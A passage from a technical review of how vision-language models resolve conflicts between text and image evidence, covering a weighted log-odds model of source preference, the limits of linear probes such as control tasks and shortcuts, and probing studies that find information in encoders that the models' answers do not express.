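where ε_cross measures how poorly what a model learns from one kind of data carries over to the other. When N is much larger than M, the first term is close to ε_cross and the second close to zero. But these are limits on the error, not the error itself. A model that is worse with images also need not side with text when the two disagree. Retraining the same model with different proportions of text and images would test the explanation directly.

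### Studies that point the other way

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, review several results that do not fit a general preference for text. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports models that favour the image. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found that the preferred source varies with the model's architecture. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) found that models favour the image more as the text query becomes more complex. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes preferences to a fixed bias combined with the model's relative uncertainty about each source.

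Most of these tests pair a clear image with a clear, conflicting passage and count how often the model follows each. A model could follow the passage because it gives text extra weight, or because the passage is stronger evidence, as it often is when it states the answer outright. To separate these explanations, a test has to vary and measure the strength of each source.

### Blurring the image and scrambling the text

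Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 conflicts: 1,000 about documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs and 765 from RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. For the first two groups, they reused misleading passages from Deng and colleagues. In one example, the photograph shows a clear blue sky, but the passage describes it as overcast and grey. Barua and colleagues tested four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

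Each image came in six versions, from sharp to heavily blurred, and each passage in six versions, with none to all of its words replaced by random ones. This gave 36 conditions per conflict. As one would hope, blurring the image moved the models towards the text, and replacing words moved them towards the image. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image for documents and towards the text for RealworldQA. For documents, even the mildest blur switched it to the text, presumably because small print quickly becomes illegible.

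The researchers measured preference as a log-odds:

s_J = log [P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q)]

Here q is the question, t is the text passage, v is the image, a_T is the answer that the text supports and a_V is the answer that the image supports. J stands for "joint", because the model has both sources. A positive s_J means the model favours the text's answer, and a negative s_J means it favours the image's. Barua and colleagues also measured the same log-odds without the image (s_T), without the text (s_V) and with only the question (π₀). They call all four measurements "probes", but these are behavioural measurements based on the probabilities of the two answers, not on the model's activations.

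The evidence from each source is the amount by which it shifts the model's starting preference:

e_T = s_T − π₀ and e_V = s_V − π₀

If the model treats text and image as independent evidence once the answer is fixed, the log-odds add up as they did for appearance and grass in the cow and horse example, so that s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀. Barua and colleagues put a weight on each source, as the earlier calculation did on the grass:

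s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

- π₀ is the preference between the two answers before the model has seen either source.
- e_T and e_V are the evidence from this particular passage and this particular image. They are different for every conflict and shrink with scrambling or blur.
- β_T and β_V are the weights on text and image. The researchers fitted one pair for each model and dataset. A weight of 1 means that a source shifts the answer as much in combination as it does alone, and a ratio β_T/β_V above 1 means that text gets more weight than the image.

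### Following the text while favouring the image

The average figures for Qwen3.5-4B on clean RealworldQA inputs show how a model can side with the source to which it gives less weight. The fitted weights are β_T = 0.477 and β_V = 0.707, so the image counts for about one and a half times as much as the text. The average evidence is e_T = 4.768 and e_V = −1.653, and the average starting preference is π₀ = −0.102, a slight lean towards the image's answer. Then

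s_J = 0.477 × 4.768 + 0.707 × (−1.653) − 0.102 = 2.27 − 1.17 − 0.10 = 1.00

A log-odds of 1.00 gives the text's answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.00)), or 73%. The text's evidence is 2.9 times as strong as the image's, which more than makes up for the text's lower weight. With both weights at 1, the log-odds would be 3.01 and the probability 95%. The weighting therefore favors the image, but not by enough to change the outcome, so a test that only counted answers would have recorded a text preference.

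For documents, the same model's weights are similar (0.542 for text and 0.820 for the image), but the image is more informative, with average evidence of −3.029 against 4.357 for the text. The weighted contributions, 2.36 for text and −2.48 for the image, almost cancel out. The change in preference between datasets thus comes mainly from the evidence rather than the weights.

### How well the sum predicts the answers

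Barua and colleagues fitted the weights only on the eleven conditions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted s_J for new conflicts in the 25 conditions in which both were degraded. The table gives the range of weights across the three datasets and the average R², which is the share of the variation in s_J that the prediction accounts for.

| Model | β_T | β_V | β_T/β_V | R² |
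|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.83–0.86 | 0.59–0.78 | 1.06–1.45 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.43–0.54 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.56–0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.70–0.77 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.96–1.27 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.46–0.60 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.86 |

On clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image for every model and dataset. This explains how Gemma3-4B can often follow the text while weighting the two sources almost equally, and it suggests that "blind faith" may not describe such results accurately. Two of the four models consistently gave the image more weight.

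The researchers compared this rule with four others that used the same measurements:

- Following whichever source the model is more confident about, and ignoring the other, lowered R² by 0.22 to 0.35. The models' answers therefore reflect both sources, not just the stronger one.
- Adding the evidence with both weights fixed at 1 lowered R² by 0.14 to 0.32, so the weights are needed.
- Letting the weight on one source depend on the evidence from the other raised R² by at most 0.001.
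- An ordinary linear regression, with a free weight on the starting preference and a constant, raised it by at most 0.017.

The last of these did show one departure from Bayes' rule. Qwen3.5-4B gave its starting preference a weight of only 0.53 to 0.66, where the rule requires 1.

A harder test replaced blur with blacked-out pixels, and random words with fluent passages that gave progressively vaguer support to the answer. Weights fitted on the old distortions predicted the new results almost as well as weights refitted to the new data, with R² at most 0.021 lower. This is good evidence that the weights reflect the model and the type of question rather than the blurring, but they may change with model size. The ratio β_T/β_V was close to 1 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.80 to 0.90 in Gemma3-12B, both mostly lower than in the smaller versions. Deng and colleagues had also found that larger models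 followed text less.

The exact values deserve some caution. Every weight in the table is below 1, which would mean that each source counts for less when the two are combined than it does alone. When Barua and colleagues fitted averages for each condition instead of individual conflicts, most weights rose and several passed 1, so noise in the individual measurements may explain part of the shortfall. The image-favouring ratios of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash persisted after this change, but some of the smaller text-favouring ones did not. The measurements also depend on the format of the answers. Gemma3-4B at first gave almost no probability to either candidate answer, partly because it tended to capitalise answers differently, and the researchers had to start its reply for it. When the models could reason before choosing between the two answers, their choices agreed with the sign of s_J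 in 75% to 82% of the cases where they chose consistently.

### What a good fit leaves open

The equation predicts what a model will answer but does not describe how it computes the answer. The fit does not show that the network represents e_T and e_V separately or adds them at a particular layer. Attention heads can mix text and image information throughout the network, and many different internal processes could produce roughly additive behavior. Evidence about the process has to come from other work, such as studies that decode the preferred source from activations, or that find and alter the heads and directions that determine the answer when the sources conflict.

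A text bias can also affect the evidence terms without showing in the weights, because e_V measures how far the image moves this particular model, not how informative the image is. If a model trained mostly on text had become poor at reading pictures, its e_V would be small, but its β_V could still be high. Someone looking only at the weights would then think the model favours vision, although its training had left it dependent on text. For the same reason, a model with weights of 1 combines its own readings of the two sources consistently, but it may not be well calibrated in the sense used earlier for cows and horses, because both readings could be wrong.

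Barua and colleagues did not vary the models' prior beliefs, and they suggest using counterfactual images to do so. The five-legged dog would not fit easily into their equation, though. They measure π₀ from the question alone, and the question asks how many legs the animal has without mentioning a dog, so π₀ could not include the fact that dogs have four. The model has to recognise the dog from the picture, which then provides evidence for "five", because five legs are visible, and for "four", because the animal looks like a dog. Both would be part of the single term e_V, and a low value would not show whether the model had missed the fifth leg or had detected it and still answered "four".

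## What a linear probe can and cannot show

When a model counts four legs on a five-legged dog, a probe can be used to check the model's activations for information about the fifth leg. This can help show whether the model detected the leg, but it cannot establish whether the model uses that information.

### Training a probe

For the dog, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Choose a property with clear labels, here whether the animal has four legs or five.
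2. Collect pictures of both kinds and label each one y = 0 (four) or y = 1 (five).
3. Run each picture through the frozen model and record the activation vector h at one layer. A transformer has one vector per patch, so the researcher must also choose a patch, average them all or use a summary token if the encoder has one.
4. Fit a logistic regression to most of the pictures.
5. Measure its accuracy on the rest.
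6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other layers.

The logistic regression computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability of five legs, w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. If w · h + b is 2, for example, p is 0.88. Fitting chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises wrong answers, especially confident ones. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because h may have more entries than there are pictures.

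The repainted pictures used to test shape against texture also have to be split by texture picture, so that no texture picture is used in both the training and the test data. There are 1,280 repainted pictures but only 48 texture pictures, so a random split would put the same elephant skin, for example, in both sets. A probe could then score well by recognising that skin.

Probe accuracy usually changes from layer to layer, but a low score does not establish that a layer lacks the property, as Barez and colleagues warn. The information may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the probe may have had too few examples. High scores also need careful interpretation. Belinkov (2021) points out in the review *Probing Classifiers* that the score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the model and its training data.

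### What to compare the accuracy with

The simplest baseline for a probe's accuracy is the score from always giving the most common answer. If 80% of the animals have four legs, a probe can score 80% without using the activations.

A second comparison uses the same architecture with random, untrained weights. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made pictures of large letters built out of small copies of another letter. They trained probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. The probes identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. A score of 60% on a trained network would therefore not be evidence that training had taught it anything about either letter.

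A probe can also memorise its labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with meaningless labels. The real task was to identify a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received one random label and kept it in every sentence, so grammar was no help and the probe had to learn the labels word by word. They define

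selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 points. A probe that scores 97% and 90% has a selectivity of only 7 points, and its higher accuracy on the real task may come from memorising. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer at similar accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

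*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an unusually clear result of this kind. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the real ones scored at least 99.97%. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap suggests that the probe learnt much of the task by itself, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. If a layer records which word it is processing, a probe can use that to look up the word's random label.

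Control tasks were designed for words, which recur, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The same difficulty applies to photographs. For the repainted pictures, a researcher could give each of the 48 texture pictures a random label, although splitting the data by texture picture already prevents a probe from relying on memorised labels for those pictures.

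Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it does. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the idea with a sender, Alice, who has to transmit the labels to Bob when both already have the activations. Using the probe's probabilities, the message takes

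L = −Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | h_i) bits

In one version, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and the probe trains on the blocks already sent before it encodes the next. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. For one property, the probe does no better than chance on the first 100 labels, which take 1 bit each. It then gives the right label a probability of 0.9, so the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, and the whole message takes about 237 bits. For another property, the probe needs 500 labels to reach 0.9, and the message takes about 576 bits. The probe ends with the same accuracy on both properties, but the first is much easier to extract.

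### Shortcuts learned by the probe

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect the wrong property. Suppose a researcher tests whether a layer encodes texture using 1,000 pictures of animals, half furry and half scaly. In these pictures, 90% of the furry animals are on grass and 90% of the scaly ones are on sand. If the layer clearly encodes the background but doesn't encode texture at all, the "texture" probe learns to predict "furry" for grass and "scaly" for sand, and scores 90% on held-out pictures from the same collection.

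Always giving one answer would score 50%. A control probe with a random label for each picture would also score about 50%, so selectivity would be an impressive 40 points. An untrained network might reveal the problem, but only if it too encoded the background well. The researcher therefore needs a test set in which each texture appears equally often on each background:

| Picture | Share of test set | Probe's answer | Result |
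|---|---|---|---|
| Furry animal on grass | 25% | Furry | Right |
| Furry animal on sand | 25% | Scaly | Wrong |
| Scaly animal on sand | 25% | Scaly | Right |
| Scaly animal on grass | 25% | Furry | Wrong |

Accuracy falls to chance (50%). The probe has learned its own shortcut, just as a classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them.

The fall in accuracy shows what the probe learned, but the layer could contain more than that. In a real case, texture might be present but harder to read than the background, so the probe relied on the background. The researcher can check this by training a new probe on balanced pictures. If the new probe scores 90%, texture is decodable from that layer.

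Where balanced pictures are scarce, a more specific control task can help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning would help it reach the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes scored higher than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

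In the invented example, the researcher would shuffle the texture labels separately within the grass pictures and within the sand pictures. A control probe could still score 90% from the background, so selectivity would drop from 40 points to zero. But this control only works for a confound that someone has thought of.

There are theoretical reasons to expect such shortcuts. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a linear probe trained towards the widest possible margin between two classes will give some weight to a second property, under certain assumptions about how that property correlates with the one of interest. The mechanism resembles the one that Puli and colleagues described for ordinary classifiers.

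*Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary linear probes with deliberately misaligned ones, which were trained to detect features that correlate with a concept but are not needed for it. The ordinary probes were often highly accurate but relied heavily on such features.

### Decodable information and used information

Even a probe that reads the right property can only show that the information is available. Because a model may or may not use it, there are four possible combinations:

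| | The model uses the information | The model does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | An easy cue in a small network whose answers follow that cue | The number of objects, read from the object patches in the last layer of a counting network |
| **Weakly decodable or not at all** | The number of objects, read from the object patches in that network's middle layers | A hard cue in a small network that has learned to follow an easier one |

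The two counting examples come from Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned vision transformers to count objects, trained probes to read the count at different depths, and transplanted activations from one picture into another to see whether the answer changed. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the patches that showed objects, but transplanting those patches had no effect, probably because the network takes its answer from a separate summary token and nothing after that layer uses the object patches. In the middle layers, transplanting the same patches strongly affected the answer, although probes recovered the count from them poorly. Each patch may have held only part of the information, which later layers combined.

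A model can encode information that was not useful even during training. Belinkov describes an experiment in which some property had the same value in every training example for a language model, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on two kinds of text-only problem. At one layer, changing the activations along a certain direction had a far larger effect than changing them along any of 100 random directions. Yet a probe limited to that direction identified the kind of problem only 54.0% of the time, while probes limited to random directions averaged 82.5% and a probe with access to the whole activation vector scored 100%. This shows that how well a probe can decode the kind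 of problem from a direction can be a poor guide to how much changing that direction affects the model. It does not quite show that the model uses information nobody can decode, because the influential direction may encode something other than the kind of problem.

The weights inside a probe can mislead in the same way. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives two counterexamples from brain research, where scientists train similar classifiers on recordings of brain activity. A simple version of the first has a hidden signal H that causes the response R. One recorded signal, X₁, is the sum of H and an unrelated signal X₂. The best way to predict R is then

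R = X₁ − X₂

Both recorded signals get large weights, although neither causes the response. In the second counterexample, X₂ causes X₁, which causes R. Once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about R, so a classifier can give X₂ a weight of zero even though it is a cause of R. By analogy, a unit's weight in a texture probe does not establish whether the model uses that unit to recognise textures.

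Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers remove that information and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes mainly to identify what to test.

### Networks with known cues

Decodability might still be a useful clue to a model's preferences. Hermann and Lampinen examined this by training networks on data in which they controlled how well each cue predicted the answer. One set of pictures combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks on these pictures, then trained linear probes on the upper layers. They always trained the probes on pictures with uncorrelated cues, even when the cues in the network's own training pictures were correlated. This protects the probes against the background problem in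 the invented example.

Before any training, colour was the easiest cue to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When a network learned to classify by one cue and the others were irrelevant, the relevant cue became more decodable, unless it was already maximally decodable. The irrelevant cues became less decodable but stayed above chance.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly. Colour was more decodable than shape after training on that pair, and shape was more decodable than texture after training on the other. In some layers, the less decodable cue was even harder to decode than in an untrained network, although it predicted every label. The more decodable cue in each pair had also been more decodable before training. The colour result fits the later behavioural finding by Scimeca and colleagues that small classifiers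 prefer colour to shape. But Hermann and Lampinen did not measure which cue their networks followed when the two conflicted, so the preference is only inferred from decodability.

A further experiment measured use separately. The inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard cue, which depended on whether exactly one of two entries was a one, a rule known as XOR that requires a network with a hidden layer. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy cue's reliability varied from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers measured a small network's reliance on each cue by testing the network on data in which the other cue no longer predicted the label.

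In a run where the easy cue was 65% reliable, probes could decode the easy cue about 75% of the time before training, but could decode the hard cue only at chance. The network learned the easy cue first. As it learned the hard cue, it used the easy one less, and the easy one became less decodable.

As the easy cue was made more reliable, the network shifted to it too early. It already preferred the easy cue at 80% reliability, although the hard cue was 90% reliable. The hard cue also became much less decodable. Nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples recovered it only slightly better, so the information was probably missing from the last hidden layer rather than stored in a form linear probes could not read.

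These results support the limited claim that decodability can track preference. In the experiments with equally predictive cues, the order of decodability was the same before and after training, so probing an untrained network may be a way to guess, with little compute, which cue a trained one will favour. The hard cue was decodable only when the network used it, but the easy cue remained fairly decodable even when it predicted nothing and the network relied on the hard one. Someone with only the probe results could have wrongly concluded that the network used the easy cue.

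The change in a cue's decodability from an untrained network to a trained one is also an imprecise measure. In another image experiment, one cue always predicted the label and a second cue was correlated with the first. Training reduced the second cue's decodability by about the same amount over a wide range of correlations, and increased it slightly only when the two cues matched 90% of the time. A probe would therefore have missed most of the variation in the correlation between the cues.

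Later studies reviewed by Belinkov disagree on whether probing results reflect what a model uses. Lovering and colleagues found that language models tended to make predictions consistent with properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length. Tamkin and colleagues found that the layers where probes performed well did not match the layers that mattered when a model was fine-tuned for the same task.

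### When a weak result means little

If a probe finds nothing, the layer may lack the information, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, develop a theory of this problem for social bias in language models that take only text. By bias they mean that activations reveal a group, such as women or men, which need not affect what the model writes. The central part of the theory assumes that:

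- A share α of the texts contains a marker of the group, such as the word "woman". The rest are neutral.
- The activations for marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters, one per group, with the same spread. The distance between their centres, in units of that spread, is s.
- The activations for neutral texts form a third cluster halfway between the two and carry no information about the label.

They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen text from one group a higher score than one from the other. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best possible value is

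AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts have a marker, one does or neither does. If neither does, the probe can only guess. Suppose that the clusters are very far apart, so that both Φ terms are close to 1, and 30% of the texts are marked. The best AUC is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or 0.755. Under these assumptions, no classifier can beat this limit, however complex it is.

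The theory also gives the smallest share of marked texts that a test can reliably detect. When the signal is weak, this is approximately

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

for n held-out texts, where z₁ and z₂ depend on how many false alarms and misses the researcher will accept. With 400 texts, cluster centres one unit of spread apart, a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, about a quarter of the texts need a marker. Below that share, a null result is better described as underpowered than as evidence of an unbiased model. (A separate part of the theory covers activations that lie on a curved surface, where a linear probe can only use the straight-line distance between clusters.)

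Hai and Li tested the theory on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2, with markers for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and category. In samples of 300 sentences where only 30% had a marker, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the predicted limit of 0.755. Across nine values of α, the predictions were typically off by about 0.015.

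The close fit in the language model experiments mainly confirms what follows from mixing in random labels. Hai and Li labeled the neutral sentences at random, so no probe could have classified them better than chance. The fit barely tests what the theory says about cluster separation, because the clusters were so far apart (s was above 8 in every case) that the predicted curve hardly depended on s. Simulations with known clusters do test this part of the theory, and the formula was accurate to within 0.006 in them.

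Two further experiments bear more directly on cue preferences. One varied how strongly the gender labels in the probe's training data correlated with whether a sentence described a profession or a character trait. On balanced test sentences, the AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. This is a real, milder version of the invented texture probe, although each AUC value came from a single sample and the values at intermediate correlations were noisy.

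In the other, a gender probe trained only on marked sentences was tested on neutral ones such as "The person works as a nurse". It separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The supposedly neutral sentences thus carried information about gender stereotypes, contrary to the third assumption. Probes trained on those neutral sentences scored 1.000, but there were only sixteen occupations. If the same occupations appeared in both the training and the test sentences, the probes could have memorised which group each occupation belonged to. A control task is meant to expose this kind of memorising.

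### Does the theory apply to images?

Labels unrelated to the input limit a probe's AUC whichever activations it uses, including those of an image encoder. If texture is visible in only 30% of the photographs and the labels on the rest are unrelated to anything in the picture, no probe can exceed an AUC of 0.755. A perfect score on close-ups of fur and scales would also be little evidence of how well a probe detects texture in ordinary photographs.

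The assumptions fit pictures less well. A sentence either contains the word "woman" or it doesn't, whereas texture can be more or less visible depending on blur, distance and lighting. Pictures without visible texture are also unlikely to be neutral. If someone labels photographs by species, a distant snake counts as "scaly" even when no scales are visible, and a probe can predict that label from the snake's outline. Hai and Li simulated this kind of leak by making three-quarters of the neutral labels match the occupational stereotype. With few marked sentences, the AUC stayed at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling towards 0.5, and adding marked sentences sometimes lowered it.

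Their thresholds should therefore not be applied to vision-language models without new measurements. A researcher could make these by planting a texture in different shares of the pictures and finding the smallest share at which the probe detects it. If the probe misses a texture planted in a fifth of the pictures, it could also miss a natural texture that is no more common or distinct, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

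## What probes have found inside vision-language models

Researchers often train probes on questions that the model itself gets wrong. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), a well-known early example, found that leading models of the time failed at simple questions about lines and circles, such as whether two circles overlap. Linear probes on image encoders reached at least 99.47% accuracy on tasks that the models failed, so the encoders had the information. Those models are long out of date, but later studies have found similar gaps and tried to find where they arise.

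### Between the encoder and the answer

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes at three points in four generative models: the output of the image encoder, of the connector and of the language model. Each probe received the average of the vectors at all positions. The researchers also scored the models' written answers to multiple-choice questions. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B:

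| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The connector loses little information. For breeds and species, the drop comes inside the language model, and a new probe on its output does hardly better than the written answer, so most of the loss happens before the model chooses its words. On one set of everyday objects, however, a probe on InstructBLIP's language model scored 95.0% while the written answers scored only 70.0%, so much of the loss came at the final step of choosing words.

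The gap between probe and model accuracy on dog breeds probably overstates how much better the model could do with the information it has. The probes were trained on labelled examples of these breeds, whereas the model had to answer without such training. Chandhok and colleagues point out that only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concern dog breeds, and suggest that the language model never learnt to interpret this part of the encoder's output. They did not test this by retraining the model with more such examples. In LLaVA-NEXT, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0% to 49.4% as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, still well below the encoder probe's roughly 90%.

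The last row of the table looks paradoxical, because the written answers contain more spatial information than the encoder seems to provide. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder is weak at spatial relations, and that fine-tuning on many spatial questions lets the language model make up for it. But the language model's only source of information about the picture is the encoder. It can't have guessed from general knowledge either, since a text-only model scored 25.6%, about chance. The encoder's output must have contained the information, and the probe missed it. A likely reason is that averaging over patches discards most of what shows where each object is. (The reversal is also specific to LLaVA-1.5. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NEXT did worse in their answers than their encoder probes.)

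The same study has some evidence on background. The researchers blacked out the main object in photographs, leaving only its silhouette. The probe on InstructBLIP's connector named the object 69.4% of the time with the original background and 46.9% on plain white. The model's written answers were right 41.7% of the time with the original background and 19.4% on white. Background added about 22 points to both the probe's accuracy and the written answers' accuracy, so information from the background carried through to the answer far better than the details of a dog's breed did.

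Chandhok and colleagues also conclude that the models rely more on texture than on shape, because reducing photographs to edge drawings hurt accuracy much more than shuffling their patches. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's written answers fell by 14.9 points with edge drawings and 1.6 points with shuffled patches. But edge drawings lack colour as well as texture, and shuffled patches still contain recognisable parts. The test measures how sensitive the models are to the disruption of each cue, so it does not contradict the preference for shape that Gavrikov and colleagues found when the two cues conflicted.

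### Slant from texture

A model can also fail to express a texture cue that its encoder represents. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, made pictures of two flat surfaces that meet in a ridge or a valley. Random polka dots cover both surfaces, and the way the dots change in size and shape is the only cue to how steeply the surfaces slant. The correct slant is

ρ = σ − s · FOV/4

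where σ is the slant that the local texture indicates, FOV is the width of the view in degrees, and s is 1 for a ridge and −1 for a valley. If σ is 45° and the view is 40° wide, the surfaces of a ridge slant by 35° and those of a valley by 55°. A model therefore has to combine the local texture with the overall shape.

Models from six open families mostly gave one of a few round answers, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the picture showed. Median errors were above 40°, and accuracy at telling ridges from valleys was about 50%, which is chance. Neither hints about the dots nor four labelled examples made a consistent difference. Yet when Zhang and colleagues probed the vision modules of four models, they found that the features correlated strongly with the geometry of the surfaces. They conclude that the models encode slant but do not express it in a graded way. One possible reason is that round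 numbers are especially common in text.

Fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average error from 48.3° to 4.7° and raised its accuracy at telling ridges from valleys to 96.8%, above the human figure of about 86%. Its answers still clustered around certain values, but these were now much closer together. The probes are better evidence than this improvement that the original model encoded slant, because they were applied to models that had not been trained on the dots, whereas fine-tuning could have added the ability. A purely behavioural test would have suggested that the original model could not detect the texture gradient at all.

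### Details that have no name

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a more general explanation, that models use visual details well when they can name them. In their main test, a model sees a marked point on one object and has to find the matching point among four on a similar object. Some points have familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others do not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. They also tested models on familiar shapes versus computer-generated squiggles, and on celebrities' faces versus those of invented people.

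They compared the written answers with answers read from the activations by picking the option whose vectors most resemble those of the marked item. They call this probing, but it trains no classifier, so it cannot learn a shortcut of its own. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, using the better of its direct and step-by-step answers. Chance accuracy is 25%.

| Items to match | Written answer | Activations |
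|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points without names | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities' faces | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Invented people's faces | 65.7% | 74.1% |

The gap is much wider for unnamed points and squiggles than for named ones, but hardly wider for unnamed faces. The activation figures come from the best-performing layer, so they are somewhat inflated. They are also lower for unnamed points and faces, which suggests that part of the difference is that these items are harder to tell apart. Step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy on the squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, which Shahgir and colleagues attribute to made-up descriptions that mislead the model.

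They looked for the names inside the language model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-predicting step to an earlier layer's activations. For a patch of a star in Gemma3-12B, the lens gave unrelated words until about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star" at about layer 34. For a patch of a squiggle, it gave "legs". The early layers may still represent the shape, because training fitted the word-predicting step only to the last layer.

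Two training experiments test the explanation directly. In the first, the researchers taught models an arbitrary name for each squiggle, using tasks that never required matching shapes between pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on matching rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary nouns such as "cup", and to 62.8% when they were random strings. The second experiment showed that the model could also learn to match shapes without being taught names. After training on 1,000 examples of the matching task itself, it scored 98.7% on new squiggles and 99% on simple mazes, a kind of shape it had not trained on.

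LLaVA fails to identify dog breeds, even though they also have names. A name helps only if the model has learnt to connect it with how the thing looks, and training data with few examples of dog breeds give it little chance to do so.

### Predicting which source a model will follow

All these methods look for a cue in the activations, whereas *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the model's preference. Its benchmark tests models that take images, sound and text. Each item combines an image, a sound clip and a sentence that point to three different answers, such as dog, cat and sheep. The image is either a photograph or a written statement shown as a picture, and the sound is either a real recording or a spoken statement. This gives four conditions, each with the same 2,000 sets of conflicting answers.

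A language model gave each answer one of eight labels. Three are for answers that match only one source (the image, the sound or the text), three are for answers that match two, and one is for answers that match none. The last, "no bias", is for answers that acknowledge the conflict, report all three sources without choosing, or decline to answer. The researchers checked 800 labels and agreed with 97.1% of them.

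Following the image was the most common outcome in eighteen of the twenty sets of results (five models in four conditions). Following the sound was the least common of the three single-source outcomes, also in eighteen sets. The form of the evidence also affected the results. With spoken statements as the sound, Qwen2.5-Omni followed photographs in 49.7% of cases but written images in 12.7%. With photographs as the image, Gemma 4 followed real recordings in 0.9% of cases and spoken statements in 25.4%.

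For these two models, Piao and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At every layer they trained one probe to predict whether the answer would match the image, one for the sound and one for the text. They left out answers that matched nothing and measured

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of matches predicted correctly + share of non-matches predicted correctly)

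so that chance is 50% even when matches are rare. The results differed between the three sources:

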